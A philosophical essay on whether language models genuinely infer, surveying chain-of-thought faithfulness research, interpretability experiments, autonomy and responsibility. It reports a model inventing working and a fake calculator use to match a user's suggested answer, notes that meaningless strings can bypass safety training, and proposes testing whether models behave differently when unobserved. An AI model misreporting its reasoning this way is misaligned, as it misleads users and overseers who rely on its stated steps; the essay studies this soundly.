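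Even so, people may sometimes draw a conclusion because they see that it follows. Suppose a participant leaves the 7 unturned, and a friend points out that a vowel on the back would break the rule. She sees the point and turns the card over, but she would have left it alone if her friend had said that 7 was a lucky number. Her response to a good reason but not a bad one is evidence that she changed her answer because she saw what followed, and this evidence doesn't depend on her account of her own mind.

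### A requirement that people can meet

McHugh and Way keep a weaker version of the taking condition, in which someone who draws a conclusion commits herself to her premises supporting it. If she considers whether they support it and decides that they don't, or can't make up her mind, she would be irrational to go on drawing it. But she needn't have considered the question at all. This version doesn't start a regress, because a person can be committed to something without already believing it, just as she can be committed to consequences of her beliefs that she doesn't believe.

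But it leaves open what makes something an inference in a creature that can't consider the question. Melis answers that the creature's conclusions must not depend on its premises by accident. Sam hates Real Madrid, and when she hears that Barcelona won, she concludes that Real Madrid lost. The teams were playing each other, so her premise supports her conclusion, but she would have drawn the same conclusion from almost anything she heard. Melis proposes that a reasoner wouldn't draw a conclusion unless the premises gave it reasonable support, and would give it up after losing a premise if there were no other reason to believe it.

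Melis suggests that a feeling of confidence or uncertainty guides such a reasoner. In some experiments, people and other animals have to say whether a pattern on a screen is dense or sparse. A correct answer earns a reward, and a mistake delays their next chance to earn one. If they can skip a trial without penalty, they tend to skip the borderline patterns. A feeling of uncertainty could lead them to do this without any thought about their own thinking.

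An engineered system could meet much of this requirement. The logic program stops deriving "the streets are wet" if its programmer deletes the fact that it rained. But if it had a rule that let it conclude anything from any premise, it would resemble Sam. A language model would come closer if irrelevant changes to the premises didn't change its conclusions, and if it withdrew a conclusion *because* it had assessed the support and found none. A signal inside it could also serve the same function as Melis's feeling of uncertainty by making it hesitate over doubtful steps. If the feeling has to be conscious, the machine would also need experiences, but the experiments only give us reason to think that something must serve this function.

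Boghossian admits that fully explicit reasoning, his grade 2.0, isn't the most common kind of inference. If only that counted as reasoning, a person who wakes up, remembers the rain and reaches for her boots would usually not be reasoning either.

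## Whether a model's written steps produce its answers

On most accounts of inference, a reasoner must reach her conclusion because of her premises. Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, but reading those steps isn't enough to check this, because the steps could be sensible and the answer correct even if the steps didn't lead to the answer.

### What the written text might be doing

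Suppose someone asks a model how many pencils a teacher has left if she buys 7 boxes of 12 and hands out 50. The model writes "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 50 = 34", and answers 34. The text might be related to the answer in any of these ways:

- It states what led to the answer. The network worked out 84 and used it to get 34.
- It helps to cause the answer but doesn't describe how. The network gets the problem wrong if it has to answer at once and right if it writes something first, but it isn't doing the subtraction that a reader sees on the page.
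- It does neither. The network settled on 34 when it read the question, and would have given that answer whatever it wrote in between.

One test is to change 84 to 94 and see whether the answer becomes 44. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls written steps *necessary* if changing them changes the answer, *sufficient* if they determine the answer, and *complete* if they include everything in the question that affects the answer. Steps are incomplete if, for example, a user adds a misleading hint and the model switches to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

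Text could meet all of these conditions and still not describe the computation. If training had led a model to write "tulip" for 84 and to use "tulip" as 84 afterwards, its answer would depend on the text, but nobody could learn the method by reading it. *State over Tokens* (2025) recommends thinking of written steps this way, as a store that carries the state of a computation from one piece of text to the next, regardless of what the steps mean in English.

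### Changing a written step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in solutions that a model had got right, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. The effect was larger on harder problems. The model reached a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on grade-school word problems, much like the one about pencils, compared with 22.3% on multiple-choice exam questions and 40.9% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks.

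The kinds of alteration differed between problems, but this doesn't explain the pattern. Even with only numbers changed, the model went wrong about sixteen times as often on multistep arithmetic from the hard collection as on the word problems.

The experiment shows that the model can do without a correct step, but not that it makes no use of the step when it is there. Jia and Mu infer from it that on easy problems the written steps are mostly decoration. But the model can still read the question, so after "7 × 12 = 94" it can work out 84 again, just as a pupil could ignore the 94 in her notes and reason her way to the right answer, 34.

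Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to measure how much each step contributes. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, asked for an answer straight away, and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too, and averaged the two differences:

score = ½ (|difference with earlier steps intact| + |difference with earlier steps altered|)

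Suppose altering "84 − 50 = 34" lowers the model's confidence in 34 only from 95% to 85% when the earlier step is intact, because the model can redo the subtraction. When the earlier step is also wrong, the same change lowers its confidence from 70% to 20%. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.10 + 0.50) = 0.30.

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. They tested eleven open models. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those in Kimi-K2.6, which has roughly a trillion weights. Another large model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy quickly collapsed when they removed the highest-scoring ones.

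By this measure, then, a few steps have most of the influence on the answer. The measure may miss some contributions, because a step that only prepares for a later one will hardly affect an answer the model has to give immediately. A low score for a checking step is also hard to interpret, because a real check can leave the answer unchanged, as when someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total.

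Other studies have looked at when a model settles on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models typically make several temporary guesses and then settle on an answer, often within a single step and well before the text ends. The steps after that don't affect the answer, and stopping there shortened the text by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examines wrong answers, which a model might be expected to choose first and justify afterwards. The models without special training in reasoning were committed to their wrong answer from the start in only 1–3% of cases, and the reasoning model in 12.4%. Much of the later text may therefore have no effect on the answer, but it would be wrong to conclude that the models usually choose an answer first and write all their steps to fit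 it.

### Irrelevant steps and strings of dots

Written text can also help a model without being about the problem. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small networks of about 380 million weights to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some of the training examples included a record of a standard search algorithm exploring the maze, square by square. A program can check every line of such a record, whereas people often disagree about whether a step written in English is correct.

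Each network learned from 500,000 examples and then tried 1,000 new mazes of the same kind.

| What each training example contained | New mazes solved |
|---|---|
| The maze and the right path | 10.0% |
| The maze, a correct search record and the right path | 79.9% |
| The maze, a search record from some other maze and the right path | 83.3% |

The third network always wrote search records that were invalid for the maze it was solving, yet writing them seems to have helped it greatly. On one unfamiliar type of maze, a network trained on irrelevant records solved 95.4%, compared with 62.1% for one trained on correct records. Rewarding right answers didn't make the records more accurate. In one case, this training raised a network's success rate from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%.

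These results show that text can help to produce an answer without describing how, but not that it always works this way. Training on half a million irrelevant records favours a network that ignores their content, so we can learn little from that network about whether networks trained on correct records do the same. In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced varying proportions of the records. Accuracy fell at first, then rose again as the proportion approached 100%. One explanation for the initial fall is that networks trained mostly on correct records do rely on their content. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that such text need not have a meaning people can read.

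Earlier research replaced a model's written steps with dots. In 2023, researchers found that commercial language models gained nothing from printing dots before an answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small networks could learn to use the dots, but only with training designed for the purpose.

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that some large models now benefit from dots without such training. One task was to solve chains of equations, such as finding 3*da* − 79 when *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21. Here the model has to find that *da* is 81 before it can answer 164. DeepSeek V3, an open model, solved 31% of these problems when it had to answer at once and 61% when a string of dots or similar filler came before the answer. Brauer and colleagues could often read intermediate values, like the 81 in this example, from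 the network's activity at the dots.

Researchers also copied the model's activity at the dots from one problem into another. This changed the second problem's answer about 35% of the time, though the model gave the first problem's answer in only 6% of cases. The dots contain no equations, but the model was using the extra positions to calculate.

When the same model wrote its steps in full, each value appeared in the network's activity just before the model wrote it down. We would expect this if the written steps described the calculation, although Brauer and colleagues made the comparison on only one task. The result also fits the finding in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) that keeping only the numbers and symbols in written steps had little effect on accuracy. In the pencil problem, then, the model may need "84" but not the words around it.

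### Approximate retrieval

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on the maze study, thinks reasoning models rely on what he calls approximate retrieval. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that he places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. A model's training text contains many problems in which someone buys things in packs and gives some away. On his account, the written steps make the pencil problem look more like those examples, which makes the model more likely to continue with the right answer. He compares the steps to words a person mumbles to jog her memory, where the choice of words hardly matters, although related ones may help.

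Valmeekam and colleagues put the idea more formally. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *A* for which

P(the model solves *T*, given *T* and *A*) > P(the model solves *T*, given *T* alone)

Training can teach a model to produce text like *A*, and the formula doesn't require *A* to make sense to people. Strings of meaningless characters can bypass a model's safety training, so text can affect a model without making sense to us.

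Kambhampati also finds it implausible that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before giving a solution, because describing the reasoning is much harder than guessing the solution. That may be true of the pencil problem, but it is surely false of a long calculation, where each step is easy and guessing is hopeless. The comparison with mumbling also fits easy problems better than hard ones. If the words barely mattered, a wrong number in them should rarely change the answer, but in Jia and Mu's multistep arithmetic, altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

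It is also unclear how far approximate retrieval differs from inference. To solve the pencil problem by recalling similar ones, a model has to put 7, 12 and 50 in the right places. If it could do this with any numbers and goods, it would have something very like a general rule, but "retrieval" would be the better word if it could do so only with numbers close to those it had seen. Kambhampati considers his account a working hypothesis, and to test it we would have to know how approximate the retrieval can be.

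Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, rejects this kind of criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that some well-known failures reported by Apple researchers came from a quirk of training that affected older models but not GPT-5.5 and its successors. Outsiders can't easily check whether the model reasons as a human would, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the unedited steps of their reasoning models. When OpenAI's model solved a famous problem about unit distances in 2026, the company released a rewritten summary of the model's steps.

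Kambhampati's critics and allies agree that results from small open models may not apply to the strongest ones. This seriously limits the maze study, which used tiny networks trained only on mazes. It is less of a problem for Zhao and colleagues, who included one of the largest open models. They found that larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, though size didn't reliably predict how many a model would have.

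### Replacing a concept inside the network

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) worked at Anthropic, so they could look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small closed models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they gave it the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to complete, and it produced "Austin" without writing any steps. It could have reproduced a similar memorized sentence, or it could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

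The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the network, in which many of the units respond to recognisable concepts. It suggested that some of the network's activity represented Texas and contributed to the answer. They then suppressed the activity for Texas in the real network and added the activity they had found for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut and the two-step route at the same time.

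Their methods gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to report the successes. A later study from Anthropic was more systematic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) identified, for each word, a pattern of activity that tends to make a model produce that word later. A model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" had the pattern for "spider", though that word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

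They tried similar replacements on 50 questions that each required an unstated middle step. The answer changed as it should in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with each of the larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Replacing the middle concept took effect at an earlier stage of the network than replacing the answer directly. This suggests that the model used the concept to find the answer, and that the replacements didn't work merely because the pattern for "spider" contained some of the pattern for "8".

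The researchers also suppressed the most active of these patterns and gave the model grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. They think this is because a model that has written down "84" doesn't have to hold the number internally. A model may therefore be able to reach 34 in two ways, through the text or inside the network. This could also explain why altering the text of an easy problem rarely changes the answer.

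### Steps that misdescribe an inference

Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which the written steps were misleading. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have solved the problem by hand and got 4. The model couldn't work out the cosine, but it wrote that it was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it, and multiplied by 5 to get 4. Inside the network, the researchers traced the 0.8 to the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would give the suggested answer. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the model's steps led to the new answer. On a problem that required the square root of 64, it always found 8, whatever answer the user suggested.

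The written steps about the cosine misdescribed how the model reached 0.8. But the model did get 0.8 from 4 and 5, and if dividing one number by another to reach a desired result is inference in a person, the false account is no reason to deny that it is inference in the model. A pupil who looks up an answer in the back of the book and invents working to fit it has to reason to do so, and people who sincerely misreport their reasons can reason too.

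The model made no inference from 23,423 to its cosine. In a version of the problem without a suggested answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation inside it. Finding no calculation is better evidence that no inference took place than a misleading explanation alone, although their method could have missed one.

### From an inner step to taking something as support

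Finding a middle step inside a model doesn't show that the model takes one thing to support another. If someone moves the carry gear in a mechanical adder, the total changes as it would with a different carry. This shows that the adder uses the carry to get its total, but nobody would say that it takes the carry to support the total.

Gottlieb and colleagues could accept the results about Dallas and spiders and still say the model only associates. "Dallas" might trigger Texas, and Texas together with "capital" might trigger Austin, just as "salt" triggers pepper. Replacing Texas with California would then start a different chain of associations.

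An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues makes this less plausible. They replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Many different operations seem able to use the same representation, much as a general rule can apply to whatever fills a certain place in it. But in a larger set of such tests, the replacement worked in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when they doubled its strength. Even a perfect score would show only that the model had general procedures, which would satisfy Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum more easily than Boghossian.

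Boghossian's condition would require that something in the model assess whether one thought supports another, and that the conclusion depend on that assessment. Zhao and colleagues found a signal that might look like such an assessment, but it seems to affect whether the model uses a step regardless of whether the step is correct. They compared a network's activity during influential steps with its activity during decorative ones, and added the difference to its activity during a step it had been ignoring. This could make the model use a correct check and fix an earlier mistake, but it could also make the model follow a step into which the researchers had put a wrong number.

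A better candidate would be a signal that is strong for "7 × 12 = 84" and weak for "7 × 12 = 94". If researchers suppressed it, the model should fail to conclude that 34 pencils were left, even though it still represented 84.

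## Whether reasoning for oneself needs ends and commitments of one's own

Suppose researchers found such a signal, and a model concluded that 34 pencils were left because it had assessed the support for that answer. A critic could still object that the model wasn't reasoning for itself. "For itself" could mean without outside help, by its own standards, or in pursuit of ends that matter to it.

Machines can already reason without outside help, if they reason at all. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, contrast a self-driving car, which finds its own route, with a remote-controlled car, which someone has to steer. An AI agent that repairs a program with nobody watching is independent in the same way as the self-driving car. People who consult dictionaries and colleagues still think for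 themselves, so needing some help wouldn't disqualify a machine from reasoning for itself.

The other two meanings are more demanding. A machine may be unable to examine its standards and decide whether to keep them, even if they don't simply belong to its designers. A teacher counting pencils wants her class to have enough, but it may make no difference to the model whether they do.

### Whether anything has to matter to a reasoner

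Haugeland, a philosopher of cognitive science, traced the computational view of thought to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reasoning is "but reckoning". But a system can reckon without caring about the total, and Haugeland's objection to the idea that computers think was that they "don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, explains that he meant computers have no sense of self that experiences such as guilt, shame and embarrassment could enlarge or diminish.

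Haugeland thought this mattered for understanding language. Suppose a dinner guest tells a joke about incompetent surgeons and then learns that his host is a surgeon. Someone translating the story into German has to keep it embarrassing, and he thought she needs to share the kind of self-awareness that makes embarrassment possible.

In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview in Eurozine, Haugeland contrasted his criticism of early language programs with Searle's. Searle's criticism applied even to programs that worked perfectly, whereas Haugeland had noticed that the early programs didn't work and tried to explain why. If part of his explanation was that the programs didn't care, today's language models are a problem for it, because they can translate the surgeon story and explain why the guest is embarrassed. They may plausibly have learned to do this from people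 who did care, but that would still mean a system can handle such language without caring. The remaining claim is like Searle's, and the failures of early programs no longer support it.

Haugeland's claim is even harder to believe about simple inferences. A severely depressed patient may care about nothing, but if a nurse tells her that it rained all night, she can still conclude that the streets are wet. Haugeland could answer that things once mattered to her, and that only a being to whom things have mattered can have beliefs. That answer needs a separate argument, because her inference doesn't seem to depend on anything she used to care about.

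### Giving oneself the law

For Kant, a will is autonomous if it gives itself the law it acts on, and heteronomous if the law comes from elsewhere, such as a ruler's commands or the agent's own appetites. Autonomy in this sense requires more than caring about something, since a dog cares about its dinner but doesn't ask whether dinner is worth pursuing.

Sanwoolu (2025) argues that machines are heteronomous. If programmers encoded Kant's duties in an AI system, it would have to follow them because they designed it to. It would also lack both kinds of freedom that Kant thought moral agents need, negative freedom (independence from causal determination) and positive freedom (the ability to govern oneself by rational principles). Sanwoolu still thinks a machine could use Kant's test of whether everyone could act on a given principle. For example, it might reject making false promises to get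 loans, because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. But it would conform to Kant's law without being the kind of agent he had in mind.

Kant thought the moral law was the same for every rational being, so giving oneself the law doesn't mean inventing it. A shop assistant who learned honesty from her manager may give correct change because she thinks cheating is wrong, not because he is watching. So a machine isn't necessarily heteronomous just because its principles came from outside.

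Negative freedom doesn't clearly separate people from machines either, since nobody has shown that human choices escape causal determination. Cogley says in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* that we shouldn't fault robots for failing to meet a standard we might not meet ourselves. Positive freedom is more useful here because it lets us ask whether a system can examine a principle and keep or reject it for a reason.

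### Ends that came from somewhere else

On the instrumental view, often associated with David Hume, an agent is rational if it chooses suitable means to its ends, wherever those ends came from. An accountant who finds every deduction her client is entitled to has reasoned well, even if she doesn't care about his money. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, similarly describes a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals.

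Suppose a company trains an agent to keep a hospital's booking software running. One night it traces a fault to a recent update. It considers reversing the update, finds that this would delete the day's appointments, and repairs the faulty code instead. Leila is a nurse at the same hospital, and her parents raised her to believe that nothing is more worthwhile than caring for the sick. She notices a patient's rash, remembers that he has just started a new drug, and calls the doctor.

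On the instrumental view, both have reasoned well, and it makes no difference that one got its goal from engineers and the other got hers from her parents. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) would treat them differently. It says that moral autonomy requires the ability to choose the goals and principles that guide one's life, whereas military robots inherit their goals from us. But Leila inherited hers too, and nobody could choose all of their values, because they would need some values to choose by.

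Formosa and colleagues give a better account because they also consider what people can do with inherited values. To be autonomous, a person must act on values that are genuinely her own and be able to reflect on them critically. Some philosophers add that reflection isn't enough if oppression has shaped it. For example, a girl may grow up believing that women shouldn't make decisions, and approve of this belief whenever she reflects on it. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people with a strongly oppressive upbringing, because training gives these systems values that they can't critically revise.

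This comparison doesn't support the view that machines only mirror reasoning. The girl may grow up to work out cleverly how to feed her family on a small income. She lacks control over her own life, but we wouldn't say she only mirrors reasoning. Formosa and colleagues also deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, because their objectives are fixed in advance. Yet they grant basic agency to bacteria, which pursue survival, even though bacteria didn't choose that goal and can't decide to give it up.

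A Kantian would want to see what the agent and Leila do when they have a reason to reject their goals. If Leila discovered that the hospital was keeping healthy patients in bed to bill them, she might decide that this wasn't looking after the sick, and resign. The agent might refuse to maintain software that helped with the fraud, but perhaps only because its training had also given it a goal of avoiding harm. Leila's objection may likewise rest on the honesty her parents taught her. If the two differ, it is in how far each could keep revising their values. Some people eventually reject even the values they grew up taking for granted.

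Ward wrote in 2025 that he knew of no tests of whether an AI system could change its goals by reflecting on them. Developers may not want a system to pass such a test. Ward points out that discussions of AI risk often assume an agent's goals stay fixed, and an agent that could reconsider its goals might end up with ones nobody had planned for.

The instrumental view has its own difficulty, which is explaining what makes something an agent's end. If an end is just whatever a thing's behaviour tends to bring about, then a stream has the end of reaching the bottom of the hill.

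### A test of commitment to a norm

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a way to find out whether a system is committed to a norm or merely conforms to it. Brandom's commitments depend on what other people may hold a speaker to, but these depend on how the system responds when its circumstances change. A committed person looks for another way when her usual method fails, and does better when she gets the chance. Fleig-Goldstein calls the general ability to do this a "meta-reflective capacity". The test would go roughly as follows:

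1. Experimenters choose a goal, such as getting sums right, and a task.
2. They identify constraints, meaning facts about the system that limit how well it does, such as the size of its memory.
3. They tighten or loosen a constraint.
4. They check whether the system still does as well as its constraints allow, changing its method if necessary.

The experimenters measure performance and signs of extra effort, such as longer computing time, so they don't have to find beliefs or desires inside the system. With the pencil problem, they might stop a model from writing out its steps, tell it that 7 × 12 is 94, or give it a calculator. A model committed to getting sums right would resist the false hint and use the calculator if it helped. Changing the font usually wouldn't test this commitment, because it wouldn't make the problem harder.

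Commitments can be stronger or weaker. If F(x) is the set of conditions that make x fail, then x has a stronger commitment than y when

F(x) ⊊ F(y)

which means that everything that makes x fail also makes y fail, and something else makes y fail too. Suppose Ana, a vegan, would eat meat only if she were starving, and Carla only if refusing would offend her host. Ben would eat it in either situation. Ana and Carla are both more committed than Ben, but the definition doesn't rank them against each other.

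Fleig-Goldstein thinks some language models have already shown limited commitments. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, OpenAI's GPT-3 would often agree, but the later GPT-4 kept to 6. Some image generators did much worse when asked for a room with no elephant. They included an elephant, and when the user complained, they apologised and drew another. Fleig-Goldstein also accepts that a toaster would be committed to toasting if it could work unplugged, fetch bread and order more online. Even a stream that finds its way around obstacles might have a very weak commitment.

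GPT-4's answer is weak evidence of a general commitment to rational norms, since its training may have taught it only not to back down on easy sums. Experimenters would learn more by showing it a plausible but faulty proof, or by asking it a question whose right answer the user would not welcome.

Passing the test would satisfy some of a Kantian's demands. Suppose a shopkeeper charges fair prices only to protect his reputation. If experimenters ensured that nobody could catch him cheating, he would start to cheat, and they would learn that he wasn't committed to fairness for its own sake. They could test a model the same way by varying whether its inputs suggested that anyone would check its work.

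However, a meta-reflective capacity doesn't seem to be enough for commitment. When a resourceful addict loses her job, she finds money elsewhere, and when the police arrest her dealer, she finds another. She may do as well as anyone could in her situation, so by this test she is committed to getting the drug. Yet she may believe that she ought to stop, and be glad if she failed to get it. Fleig-Goldstein starts from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's idea that a committed person is prepared to criticise herself for falling short, and this addict isn't prepared to criticise herself for failing to get the drug.

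A Kantian would also object that the experimenters choose the goal. If Ana heard a good argument against veganism and gave it up, the test would record a limit to her commitment, just as if she had given in to hunger. For Kant, being able to change one's principles for good reasons is part of autonomy. The test could measure how firmly a system holds to a norm, but not whether it does so because it judges the norm good.

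### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used a similar distinction in 2015 to argue against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each decision. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, describes two separate arguments. One is that moral judgment can't be reduced to a list of rules, and that machines can only follow rules. The other grants, for the sake of argument, that a machine could make all the right decisions:

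1. It is wrong to send someone to make life-and-death decisions in war if he will make them for bad reasons or for no reason, even if he decides correctly.
2. An autonomous weapon doesn't act for reasons at all.
3. So it is wrong to deploy autonomous weapons, even if they decide correctly.

Purves and his colleagues support premise (1) with two imaginary soldiers in a just war. A racist soldier obeys all the rules of war but fights because he hates the enemy's race. A sociopathic soldier also kills only people he is permitted to kill, but is unmoved by their deaths. They think it would be wrong to deploy either soldier, and that the weapon resembles the sociopath. They allow that other considerations, such as a machine making fewer mistakes, could outweigh this objection.

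One reply is that real soldiers aren't ideal either. Young (2022) argues in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* that a machine incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. This is a good reply to the conclusion about deployment, but it doesn't address premise (2). Madock instead imagines a war in which machines fight only other machines in an empty zone. Nobody dies, yet the argument would still imply that the war is wrong. This objection seems unfair to Purves and his colleagues, because machines that destroy only machines aren't making decisions about life and death.

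Cogley rejects premise (2). A system that learns to play chess well becomes sensitive to considerations such as the safety of its king, which guide its moves and which it can learn to weigh differently with experience. A military robot could also become sensitive to whether someone is a civilian. If it holds its fire because a person is a civilian, and would have fired at a combatant, it is natural to say that this was its reason.

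But a soldier who fears a court martial may spare civilians just as carefully, and he would be responding to the right fact but not for the right reason. Cogley's chess example shows that a machine can respond to relevant facts, but doesn't show that it could care about civilians rather than about avoiding a penalty. Whether a trained robot has either motive is the same problem as whether a goal it got from training can be its own.

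The argument is weaker against machine reasoning in general. Someone can conclude that the streets are wet for the right reason, that it rained, even if she only wants to win a bet. If a machine's conclusion depended on its premises in the right way, the machine's lack of a moral motive would be no objection to calling that conclusion an inference.

### Whether a machine could take the blame

Motives and commitments matter much more for responsibility. Suppose the enemy recently used a false surrender as a trap, so an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers waving white flags. Cogley adapts this case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody could properly take the blame. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and the officer who sent it didn't control its decisions. Sparrow also thought punishing something means making it suffer, which rules out punishing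 the machine.

Cogley thinks a future machine could be responsible without being able to suffer. A robot that worked well among people would have to learn from their criticism, so it would need what Cogley calls "machine guilt". This state represents an action as wrong, represents how serious the wrong was, and makes the robot revise its later judgments, but it needn't hurt. But a simple program could label its errors, rank them and adjust itself, and we wouldn't blame it for anything. Cogley's robot would also need to understand the criticism well enough to tell when it was unfair.

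Fleig-Goldstein holds that responsibility depends on why a system failed. A driver may miss a speed sign because another car is overtaking her dangerously, which excuses her. If she misses it because she is upset about work, she deserves a fine. If she repeatedly drives drunk, she should lose her licence, because she has shown that she isn't a competent driver. Machines fail in less familiar ways, such as losing track of the middle of a long document, and people haven't yet decided which of these to excuse.

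*Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a forum post, points out that people used to find out whether someone could answer for an action by asking for her reasons. A language model can give reasons whether or not there is anyone to hold responsible. Another writer replies that a model also can't make amends or pay a penalty. Even if this is right, models might still reason without being responsible, as toddlers do.

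### Whether agency without feeling gives moral standing

Something has moral standing if we can owe it duties for its own sake. On a view commonly attributed to Kant, we owe such duties only to rational agents, so torturing a bear would be wrong only because of its effects on ourselves or other people. Most people who work on animal ethics reject this view because the bear can feel pain. They base moral standing on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

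Formosa and colleagues discuss a being about which these views disagree, a "philosophical Vulcan" who is conscious and has aims but never feels pleasure or pain. They suggest that the Vulcan has standing because it can be consciously aware that its interests have been frustrated. They contrast it with a possible machine that weighs moral principles and acts on them in many new situations without being conscious of anything.

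| Case | Standing rests on rational agency | Standing rests on sentience | Standing rests on conscious awareness of one's interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bear | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Vulcan | Yes | No | Yes |
| The unconscious machine | Yes, if its agency is genuine | No | No |

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) considers both agency and sentience relevant to whether AI systems have moral standing. Fleig-Goldstein explains that agency here means pursuing goals through states like beliefs and desires, which is less than Kant required and doesn't involve being answerable to anyone.

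The best reason to think that agency could be enough for moral standing is that we can wrong people without making them feel worse. If a man promises his sister that he will publish her novel after her death, but burns it instead, he has wronged her though she will never know. But she was once able to care about the novel. Her case shows that a wrong needn't be felt, but it doesn't show that we could wrong something that never felt or cared about anything. Haugeland's idea that things must matter to a thinker is therefore more convincing as a condition on moral standing than on inference.

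The choice between these accounts also affects what people may do with machines. Madock describes a paradox about autonomous weapons. If we may deploy a weapon only when it can be responsible for what it does, it must be capable of moral reasoning at a human level. But anything capable of that deserves full moral consideration, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a person. Cogley, like Formosa and colleagues, can avoid the paradox by holding that a machine might be a limited kind of moral agent without having moral standing. Someone who bases moral standing on rational agency still faces it, and would have to take seriously Ward's suggestion that controlling AI systems may be unethical if they are persons.

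Asking a system whether it has feelings or aims of its own won't tell us much if its developers have trained it to give a particular answer, because it would give that answer whether or not it was true. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* advises companies not to train models simply to deny having consciousness, agency or welfare, and recommends measured answers instead.

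## What a system's failures and its new proofs show about how it works

A system's mistakes are better evidence of how it works than its description of itself, which may only reflect its training. A pupil who gets every three-digit sum right and every four-digit sum wrong probably hasn't learned a general way of adding, even if she can recite the rule.

### Sums that are too long

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) looked for this pattern in language models. They trained six small models on 50,000 additions each, with numbers up to a certain length. They then tested the models on new sums of the same lengths and on sums with slightly longer numbers.

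| Model | Weights | Longest numbers in training | Correct at trained lengths | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | about 125 million | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 125 million | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 135 million | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 600 million | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
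| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 7 billion | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Some of these models were far from perfect even at the trained lengths. When the researchers built in extra information about the numbers, such as their individual digits, all six got more than 97% right at those lengths. But they got only between 27% and 73% right on numbers with one or two extra digits, and at most about 10% on numbers with three or four extra digits.

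Barman and colleagues connect this collapse with Kripke's sceptic, who claims that your past sums fit quaddition as well as addition. But the sceptic would say the same about someone who had added correctly at every length anyone had tried, so the collapse doesn't support his claim and success wouldn't have refuted it. The experiment instead tests whether training gave these models a method of adding that works for numbers of any length, and evidently it didn't.

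A person who makes a mistake in a 40-digit sum usually knows how to add. If she gets each column right 99% of the time, she will get the whole sum right only about 67% of the time, because 0.99^40 is about 0.67. Her mistakes will fall in different columns on different attempts, and she can find them by checking.

Slips like these can't explain Llama-3.2-1B's failure on 16- and 17-digit sums. If it had kept making mistakes at the same rate per column, it would still have got roughly 90% of them right, but it got only one in a thousand right.

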